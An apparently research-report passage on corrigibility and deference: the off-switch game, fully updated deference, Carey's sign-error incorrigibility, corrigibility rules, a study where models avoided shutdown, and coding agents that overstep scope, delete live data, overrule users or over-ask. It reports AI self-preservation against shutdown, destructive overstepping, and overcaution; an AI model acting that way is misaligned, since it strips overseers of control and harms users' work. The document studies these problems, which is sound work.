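The first two rows contain a perfect planner with reward R and a perfectly perverse planner with reward −R. The noisy-choice model has the same symmetry, because exp(β × R) equals exp(−β × −R). It avoids the perverse reading only because researchers require β to be at least zero. This requirement is sensible, but data on how people push robots cannot establish it.

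Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the perverse account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The two accounts differ by little more than two minus signs, so their programs are nearly equal in length.

The last two accounts in the table are also about as simple as an account can be. Every account must contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour, and these two contain little more than that. If the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour were a million bits long, the account in which she wants to do exactly what she does might be only a few hundred bits longer.

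These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that a realistic account of a person is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias in each situation. They argue for this but don't prove it, and call it a conjecture. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a preference for simplicity can't rule out the degenerate accounts as long as they are nearly as short as any other.

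Being cautious about the person's goals isn't enough either. If any reward function is possible, then whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

### Assumptions that restore the distinction

People often agree about whether someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think a robot needs some of these assumptions too, and they want to find the smallest set that works.

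The simplest approach is the noisy-choice model, which Bobu, Merker and their colleagues use. It works well when errors are random, but people also err in consistent ways. If someone always takes the last biscuit despite wanting to lose weight, the model will infer that they don't want to lose weight. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman therefore include specific biases in their model, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, while inferring the person's preferences. This helps only with biases the designers have thought of.

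Another method starts by assuming that a person's choices are noisy, then adjusts its model of how the person plans to fit their systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version promising. They are less hopeful about research that treats biases as a good use of limited mental effort. They argue that working out which biases qualify would be extremely hard, and that the idea assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

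One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In the paper's example, Alice holds a full house in a poker game. Bob can beat her only with four tens, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She makes the same call in both cases, but she bases it on the odds from the cards only in the first.

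This works if an observer can read Alice's reasoning and knows what each part refers to. The variable names in a computer program might be enough of a guide, but deciding that a pattern of activity in a human brain stands for "the chance of winning" requires a further assumption.

Asking Alice has the same limit, because her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that she understands the question and answers honestly. Merker's robot relies on a similar assumption when it gives extra weight to the feature it has named, and the improvement in the user study depended on that weight.

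These assumptions are easy to defend in a kitchen, where a robot can safely infer that a woman who pushes away hot coffee doesn't want it in her lap. The theorem matters more where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice in a gamble was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A robot that learned from one participant's judgments would classify some other participants' considered choices as errors.

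The classification also affects how much control the robot leaves to the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a robot is confident about someone's goals and models the person as pursuing them badly, it can expect a better result, by its own measure, from taking over the person's decisions. Those could include a decision to switch the robot off.

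## A robot deciding whether to accept being switched off

In this section, a deviation is a person's decision to switch off a robot that estimates its next action would benefit her. She may have seen a danger that the robot missed, or she may have misunderstood what it was about to do. If the robot can disable its own off switch, it has to decide how far to trust her judgment before she tries to switch it off.

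### Three choices

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot tries to maximise a person's benefit but is unsure how much she would gain from a certain action. Call the gain U, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot can:

- act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
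- announce the action and wait, which is worth U if she allows it and 0 if she switches the robot off

A fully rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore always yields the larger of U and 0. Acting yields U even when that is a loss, and switching off yields 0 even when she would have gained. On average, then, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two:

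E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Asking is then only slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

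The result depends on the link between her choice and her interests. If lightning tripped the switch instead, it would be as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, and waiting would have no advantage. The robot must also be uncertain about U. If it were sure, waiting couldn't improve its choice, and any chance of human error would make waiting worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different formal model.

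### When the person can err

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

A small example shows where the limit lies. An action gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 with probability 0.3, so acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4. The person makes the wrong choice in a share ε of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

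0.7 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.3 × ε × 10 = 7 − 10ε

This is more than 4 only when ε is below 0.3. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so waiting is better only when ε is below 0.05.

| Robot's confidence in the action | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Value of waiting if she errs in 20% of cases | Robot waits if she errs in fewer than |
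|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 5 | 30% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1% |

The limit in the last column is always the robot's own chance of being wrong. This robot defers only while it believes the person is wrong less often than it would be.

The reason is that the robot can work out in advance what it would conclude if she pressed the switch. If she errs in 20% of cases, a press would lower its confidence from 70% to 37%, and it would then judge stopping the better choice. But if it started at 95%, a press would only lower its confidence to 83%. It would still expect to do good by carrying on, so it bypasses the switch before she can press it.

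The robot tolerates more human error when a bad action could lose more. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure its action is good will wait for a person who errs in up to about 34% of cases. Like the cost rule, the robot compares expected losses, which is equivalent to comparing error rates only when the possible gain and loss are equal.

Neth points out that even if Alice always knows what she wants, Rob could mishear a yes as a no. In the second hotel example, asking is only half a point better than booking, so Rob should book without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2% of her answers. In the first, where Rob is less sure, the limit is about 31%. Neth adds that a robot whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid even free information, because the information could mislead it.

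Designers might try to make the robot defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it reduced the robot's value to the person, and more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from. The value falls because a robot that can't tell which actions are promising has little useful to propose.

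### The gain from disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from off switches to orders in general. In its model, a person gives an order each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's goals from all her orders so far and takes the action that best serves those goals.

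They proved that, with a correct model of the person and her possible goals, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, it gains by averaging out the noise in a person's choices, but it can only gain if it sometimes disobeys. In simulations, it obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. When people erred more, it could eventually gain more over the obedient robot, but it learned more slowly because their orders were poorer evidence of their goals.

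The advantage can disappear if the model is misspecified. When the simulated robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but still did better than if it had simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

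They also designed a check for missing features. The robot adopts whichever goal makes the person's orders most probable. After a single order, such a robot should nearly always agree with that order, because it has no other evidence. So the robot obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and calculates whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when the model was complete.

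Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. The people in their simulations had random preferences and made random errors of the kind the robot's model assumed. Real people's errors are often systematic, so the simulations probably overstate what a robot would gain by disobeying.

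### A robot that would rather learn first

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person's interests only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *Updated deference* argues that uncertainty about people's goals gives an AI a reason to learn from them, but not to let them switch it off. In an invented example, a robot thinks people have one of two goals, each equally likely, and scores each plan from 0 to 100 by how well it would serve the true goal.

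| Robot's plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pick one goal now and pursue it | 50 |
| Accept being switched off and leave people to pursue their goal themselves | 60 |
| Prevent the switch-off, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 95 |

The robot accepts being switched off when only the first two plans are available, but resists when the third is added. Resisting does people no harm if one of the two goals is theirs, since they get 95 instead of 60. But if they want something else, the robot will settle on the wrong goal and won't let anyone correct it.

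Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. In an exchange with Yudkowsky printed in the article, Russell replies that such an AI starts out certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. If they excluded the true goal but included one that was 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He adds that "keep observing" is also an action, so by the logic of the game the AI should announce it and wait for permission unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

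Yudkowsky answers that an AI will stop asking once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He argues that the AI can foresee that point and will protect itself now to reach it. He also believes that any rule we can currently write for learning human goals would end up far from what people value.

Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. The robot experiments by Bobu and colleagues show that designers do leave out goals that people have, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that watching behaviour can't reveal every missing goal. So uncorrectable errors are possible. Neither result shows how large they would be, and Russell's first reply works only if they are small. His second reply works if the person is rational. If the person makes errors, the worked example applies again,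 and the more the robot trusts its future judgment, the less human error it will tolerate.

Lasting uncertainty about the goal doesn't guarantee that a robot will defer to people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a robot can learn, which arises when the same human action is best under two goals. Suppose pressing the switch is the only good response under one goal and one of four equally good responses under another. If the robot starts by giving each goal a 50% chance, a press by a flawless person raises its belief in the first goal only to 80%. But *updated deference* points out that an AI with doubts it can't resolve will act on the average of the remaining goals. If people can find a plan that does fairly well under all of them, a more capable AI can probably find a better one.

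### An error the robot cannot suspect

Programming errors can remove a robot's incentive to listen. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows this with a series of small games. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows. One robot in ten has a sign error in its software, so it calculates 54 where the true value is −50.

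The risky action is worth either 2 or 54 to the faulty robot. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person tells it about the hidden fact can change its choice, and it ignores her order to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. The person can't gain more than 2 in any game, so she expects to lose overall, whatever orders she gives. Carey then tries several repairs.

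| Design | What the faulty robot does when told to shut down | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Free to ignore the order | Carries on | Negative |
| Hard-coded to obey the order | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but able to avoid situations where the switch works | Avoids them | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do the sound robots | 0 |
| Same reward for shutting down as for carrying on | Shuts down only if avoiding the switch has a cost | Positive or negative |

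In the second design, the sound robots take the safe action and earn a payoff of 1 in 90% of games, and the faulty ones stop before doing any harm. The last design is fragile because a robot will avoid the switch if it gains even slightly from doing so, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts.

Carey also describes an error that would defeat the check by Milli and colleagues. If the software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot predicts the person perfectly whenever she chooses the good one. It therefore passes the trial period, then performs the bad action every time.

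A defender of the off-switch game can reply that its theorem assumes the robot has correct beliefs about what its uncertainty covers. If the designers had allowed for a possible sign error, a shutdown order would again give the robot useful information. Carey accepts that the theorem holds for error-free robots, but says a robot can't feasibly reason about every possible error. People also need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed. MCAS had this problem on Lion Air 610, where nothing the pilots did could change its reading of the angle of attack.

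### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is an older or a newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

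| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she must decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. This policy is worth 1 overall. The assistant does better if it runs older code without asking and waits only when the code is newer. She then knows from its question that the code is newer, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This policy is worth 1.75, even though the assistant sometimes runs code she would have stopped if she had known its type.

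If the assistant can tell her the type of code, she can approve exactly the code that will work. That is worth 2, and the assistant can wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone, and a full report from the other side gives it that knowledge.

But partial improvements can reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, it waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, although it defers less. Giving the assistant a few more possible messages can have the same effect.

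These assistants share the person's goals exactly, so she would approve of the policy even when it has them act without asking her. An assistant with the wrong goals could also run code without asking, and an observer might not be able to tell the two apart. That is a reason to prefer the full report where practical, since it achieves the best result and leaves her in control.

### Deference as a rule

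Any robot that decides whether to defer by making an estimate can lose its reason to defer if the estimate is wrong. Designers can instead make the robot obey an order to stop regardless of its estimate. Carey suggests a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it.

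More recent proposals build acceptance of shutdown into the robot's goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that a small set of goals is enough to make a robot accept shutdown in an adapted version of Garber's game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that the method is lexicographic, meaning a lower goal counts only when the higher ones are tied, and that it doesn't require the robot to be unsure what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an existing goal into one under which the robot shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the order, and otherwise pursues the original goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. Non-Archimedean utilities let some goals matter so much that no amount of a lesser goal can outweigh them.

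The worked example illustrates the downside of a rule. A robot is 95% sure of its action, and a person errs in 20% of cases. The robot would act if it relied on its own estimate, but the rule makes it wait.

| Actual chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as the robot estimates | 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 60%, because the robot is overconfident | 2 | 4 | +2 |
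| 5%, because of a sign error | −9 | −1.5 | +7.5 |

If every robot were either sound or had the sign error, the rule would be worth having only if more than one in six were faulty. Few designers would release a robot that unreliable, so for decisions with small, equal stakes the rule probably does more harm than good. But if a bad action loses 100, a sound robot would wait for this person anyway, so the rule loses nothing. The case for the rule is strongest where a mistake would do serious harm.

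In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls the loss of performance a "safety tax" and argues that existing technical solutions make it high. He says that to address arguments about existential risk, a robot needs to accept shutdown only when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Such a rule would interfere less with ordinary work. But if the robot has to recognise those situations itself, the rule again depends on the robot's estimate, and a robot with Carey's sign error would fail to recognise the danger.

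Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that tested language models on a simple version of such a rule. Thirteen models worked through maths problems and were told partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down.

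Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. That seems plausible, since the models had been told to finish a task and the first warning didn't specify which instruction took priority. The experiment involved no serious harm and used models that developers have since replaced, so it provides little evidence of how newer systems would behave when more is at stake.

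A rule also has to specify whose orders count. Milli and colleagues want a self-driving car to give up control when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident. Checking who is at the controls, as a rule requires, is much easier for the car than estimating how likely each person is to be right. With such a rule, the owner can stop the car even if it has misjudged the road.

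## Coding agents that find changes they did not make

A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them and run commands, often on the user's computer while the user is also working on it. Suppose an agent is reorganising the part of a program that contacts a payment server. Between two of its edits, the time limit in one file changes from 30 seconds to 300. The agent cannot tell why from the new value alone. The user may have raised the limit on purpose because a colleague told her the server is slow this week, she may have typed an extra zero, or a script that copies settings between machines may have overwritten the old value.

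The new value is a deviation because the agent expected the file to contain something else. An instruction that looks wrong to the agent raises much the same problem, and most of the measured evidence is about instructions.

### Stop and ask, or carry on

OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) contains the full standing instructions for its coding agent, Codex, as of September 2025. If the project already contains edits Codex didn't make when Codex starts work, it must never revert them unless the user asks. It should ignore them in unrelated files and work around them in files it has recently edited. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it must "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed".

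The cost rule supports the ban on reverting. Git, which most projects use to record their history, normally keeps no copy of edits until someone commits them to that history, so restoring the last committed version can destroy a morning's work. Leaving an error in the file usually does less harm, because the user can still correct it. If we score the harm of an uncorrected error at 100, a lost deliberate change at 1,000 and a question at 5, the agent should revert a change only when it is more than 99.5% sure that the change is an error.

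The order to stop is harder to justify. OpenAI's stated reason for the ban is that the user made the changes, but a second agent or a tool that formats the code at every save can also make them. Under the same assumptions, a question is worth asking only if the chance of an error is above 5%. If 2% of unexpected changes are errors, an agent that stops at each one wastes more of the user's time than it saves. The September prompt also allows a setting in which the agent may never ask for approval to run a command and has to work around obstacles, but it has no instructions for how such an agent should stop and ask.

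Later instructions put more emphasis on continuing to work. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* keeps the order to stop, bans amending commits, and bans using destructive git commands without approval. But it also tells the agent not to end its turn with clarifying questions unless it is "truly blocked". An agent that notices the 300-second limit isn't blocked, so the order to stop conflicts with the rule against ending on questions. A copy of Codex instructions on Tech Dev Notes, a site that collects developer material, also keeps the order to stop.

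The wording for GPT-5.5 no longer seems to include it. The evidence is second-hand, from docs.rs' *lha 1.0.2*, a third-party coding agent whose instructions look like Codex's with the product name changed. Under those instructions, the agent should assume that unexpected changes came from the user or from generated output, leave them in place and work with them. It should ask only if the changes make the task impossible.

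OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* is a guide for developers who build on newer models, so it may differ from Codex's own instructions. It has no rule about unexpected file changes but suggests general rules about when to ask.

| Instructions for | If unexpected changes appear | When to ask in general |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | Stop at once and ask | Only when needed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Stop at once and ask | Only if truly blocked |
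| GPT-5.5 (third-party copy) | Keep them, work with them, and ask only if the task becomes impossible | If it is unclear whether the user wants a destructive command |
| GPT-6.2 (developer guide) | No specific rule | If the scope changes significantly, the agent is blocked, the user has a decision to make, or the next step is destructive or irreversible |

All the versions that cover the user's existing edits tell the agent not to revert them. How readily the agent interrupts has changed. The change is probably sensible if most unexpected edits are harmless, but the GPT-5.5 condition for asking, that the edits make the task impossible, is poor. If the user accidentally added a zero to a time limit, making it ten times too long, the agent could still finish its task. It would build on the mistake, and this rule gives it no reason to mention what it found.

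The GPT-6.2 guide handles this case better by recommending that the agent make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. An agent that followed this advice would keep the 300-second limit, finish the job and note in its report that the limit had changed. The user can read the note in a few seconds, and she can act on it because she knows what she meant to type.

OpenAI also describes two ways to make questions or collisions less disruptive. Developers can give the agent a tool for asking a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent can also work in a separate copy of the project, so that its edits stay apart from the user's until somebody merges them. A third option is OpenAI's Plan mode, in which Codex gathers context and asks its questions before it changes any code, while the user is still paying attention. But a planning session can't cover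 a change that happens an hour later.

### Complaints and accidents

Written rules don't show how agents behave in practice. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a post on OpenAI's forum, LEFTERIS1 complained that Codex sometimes kept editing when the task was only to find a fault, and that it did not reliably follow instructions such as "wait for approval before patching". This is one user's anecdote about one project, and it concerns unwanted edits rather than overwritten work.

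*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists accidents in which agents from several companies took irreversible actions on live systems. In one, an agent working on a test environment at the software company PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups, and car-rental businesses that relied on the system lost service. Such reports show that an agent can destroy work nobody asked it to touch, but like the studies that collected only hospital errors, they can't show how often this happens.

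### Guessing which object the user meant

Ji and colleagues also measured how agents behave when an instruction leaves something out. Their test, UnderSpecBench, uses 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service, modelled on documented incidents and the known behaviour of tools. They worded each job in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. A vague instruction might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit the description. For each job, the files and the right action stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording.

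The agents worked without asking for confirmation of each command. Afterwards, a program compared the files and services with their earlier state. A run counted as a safe success if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else, and as an overstep if it changed the wrong object or did more than the job required.

Across five combinations of model and software, agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27% to 46% of all runs. Unclear targets caused most of the problems. When the instruction named its target exactly, 68% of actions were safe successes, compared with only 9% for the vaguest targets. Agents still acted in 36% to 81% of the runs with the vaguest targets.

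The agents also took little account of how much damage a mistake could do, although the cost rule depends on it. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared or live systems. Jobs that changed running services were the most dangerous. There were two groups of these jobs, and agents exceeded the scope of the task in 60% of runs in one and 77% in the other.

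Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not consistently more often when the intention was vaguer or the danger greater. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a question somebody can answer, such as which branch the user means. This is encouraging for the changed time limit, since "Did you mean to set this to 300?" is equally easy to answer. However, the experiment doesn't test that case directly, because nobody changed a file while the agent was working.

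### The same model in different software

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and runs its commands. Ji and colleagues ran Codex-5.1-mini in two harnesses, OpenAI's own Codex and OpenCode, which works with models from many companies.

| What the model did | In OpenCode | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 25.3% | 15.5% |
| Overstep | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| Asked a question | 10.5% | 31.8% |
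| Stopped with only an analysis, plan or dry run | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Refused | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The model asked three times as often in Codex. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask, though they didn't test that explanation. They advise people to choose a harness with this feature.

Their figures only partly support the advice. A question is more useful to the user than a dry run that leaves the job undone, and Codex produced fewer dry runs. But oversteps didn't fall, and safe successes fell by ten percentage points, so the extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and harmless stops. The loss of correct actions would be smaller with a real user, who would answer the question so that the agent could finish the job. But this wouldn't help in the one-third of runs in which the agent should have asked but didn't.

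The choice of model mattered more. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in OpenCode and 45% in Anthropic's Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2%. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes (37%) but also the most oversteps (46%), so a test that counted only finished work would have ranked it first.

Two of the three models were small, and developers have since released stronger ones. *AM-Bench* (2026) also compares models and harnesses on tasks with missing information, and benchmarks like it can show whether later agents guess less.

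### Following a wrong diagnosis

Sometimes an instruction is clear but mistaken. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 short Python programs, each with a bug. Each model tried to repair every program with a correct diagnosis, with a wrong one, and with none.

In one program, which traces a path on a grid, the code called a method named "to_back", but the programmer had misspelt the name as "to_backt" in the definition. The wrong diagnosis stated confidently that the bug was in the code that handles right turns. The model Qwen3-Coder followed the diagnosis, rewriting that code and leaving the misspelt name alone, and the program passed 5 of its 99 tests.

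The table gives the share of programs that passed every test after the repair, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | With the correct diagnosis | With the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The last three models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none, failing to fix some bugs they could have fixed without help.

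Jaiswal and colleagues also showed each model the wrong diagnosis separately and asked whether that diagnosis identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly said it didn't. The researchers conclude that models recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway. But this second test contained only wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Showing how well the models can tell the difference would require testing them on correct diagnoses too.

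What the user asked for also matters. If a user tells an agent to change the right turn, the agent does nothing wrong by making the change and adding "but I think the bug is elsewhere". The researchers scored only the code, so that reply could not earn credit.

The researchers then took cases in which the first wrong diagnosis had left a program worse than before, and gave the model up to five more wrong diagnoses, each with a test the program was failing. Models were no more likely to depart from the wrong diagnosis in the fifth round than in the first. When the models were allowed to repair the damaged programs without further advice, most programs were still broken after five attempts. The models had already done badly on these problems, so the result is little guide to how often a single piece of bad advice does lasting damage. But it does show that models can be given contrary evidence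 and still not act on it.

Most of these tests used little or no extended reasoning, which is the working that some models write out before they answer. When the researchers allowed more reasoning on a sample of 100 problems, most models used up their allowance before producing any code. It is therefore hard to judge the paper's claim that reasoning doesn't help.

### Correcting a user who meant what they wrote

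Reasoning can also lead a model to overrule the user. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) altered 84 well-known maths problems and 80 logic puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. One puzzle begins like Fibonacci's, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, but its rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model concluded that this must mean "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic about moving discs between pegs). A model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

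Jang and colleagues call this pattern "input distrust". They compared models with and without extended reasoning, and counted only answers in which the model had first understood the puzzle's conditions correctly. This excluded cases where the model misread a condition rather than overruling it.

| Model | Altered puzzles solved without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
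| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% |

The last row shows that the effect isn't universal. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests covered only maths and puzzles. A coding agent with the same habit would be a nuisance to anyone with an unusual requirement. It might mistake the 300-second limit for an error and change it to the more usual 30.

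Still, Jang and colleagues accept that attributing an odd condition to user error isn't inherently wrong. Most people who send a model a puzzle about breeding rabbits probably want the Fibonacci sequence, and some will mistype it. Blaming user error counts as a failure in this study because the researchers wrote every odd condition on purpose.

### Opposite failures

The unusual instruction is always wrong in Jaiswal's experiment and always right in Jang's. An agent that distrusted every surprising instruction would resist all the bad diagnoses but get the infertile rabbits question wrong. One that obeyed every instruction would do the reverse. Neither set of tests measures how often real users who write something odd have made a mistake.

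Suppose 100 users each give an instruction that looks wrong, and 30 of them have made a mistake. An agent that always obeys gets 30 cases wrong, and one that always substitutes the usual instruction gets 70 wrong. If 70 users have made a mistake, these figures are reversed. Training that only pushes a model towards obedience or correction reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. An agent that could recognise 80% of the mistakes and 80% of the deliberate unusual instructions would get 20 wrong in either case.

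Jang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. On altered competition maths problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) raised its score from 33% to 54%. On the original problems, the same limit lowered its score from 75% to 31%. Hard problems need a lot of working, so this drop doesn't purely reflect trust in the user. But a developer who used this fix would get a model that is better at respecting unusual conditions but worse at ordinary work. Gentler prompts that addressed the habits behind the errors, such as by assuring the model that the problem had no typos, raised the score on the altered problems only to 38–45%.

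Prompts that make an agent more persistent don't solve the problem either. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers developers optional wording that tells the model never to hand a task back when it is uncertain, but to work out the most reasonable approach and continue. This reduces the number of questions, but it doesn't help the model judge whether the user's odd instruction or its own expectation is the mistake. Jang's models went wrong while following what seemed to be the most reasonable approach.

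The agent can check some kinds of instruction for itself but not others. A diagnosis is a claim about the program, so the agent can make the suggested change, run the tests and report that the bug remains. The time limit is a choice based on something a colleague told the user. No test of the program can show that 300 was a typing error, just as no check of the medication record could reveal the conversation at the bedside. An agent should therefore test the claims it can, and ask only about choices that would have serious consequences if they were wrong.

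### What too many questions cost

Ji and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic gives this as a reason for an automatic mode, since people who approve nearly everything tire of being asked. OpenAI has had a similar concern about GPT-6.2 Astra, which may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. OpenAI supplies wording that makes the model continue.

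The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that the requests waste time. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a day, each takes the user 20 seconds, and each of the seven refusals prevents a mistake that would take ten minutes to repair. The requests take 33 minutes and save 70. If the user tires of them and approves half without reading, but each still breaks her concentration for 20 seconds, they would save only about 35 minutes, barely more than they take. Her approval rate would rise to about 96%.

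A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the agent had become more reliable and needed less supervision, when the user had merely stopped checking. As with override rates for prescription alerts, somebody has to examine a sample of the approved actions to find out which happened. To check whether an agent's questions about unexpected changes work, a developer could compare the user's answer with what she later did to the file. If she confirmed the 300 seconds and changed it back to 30 the next morning, the question didn't work.

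## European law on systems that detect deviating decisions

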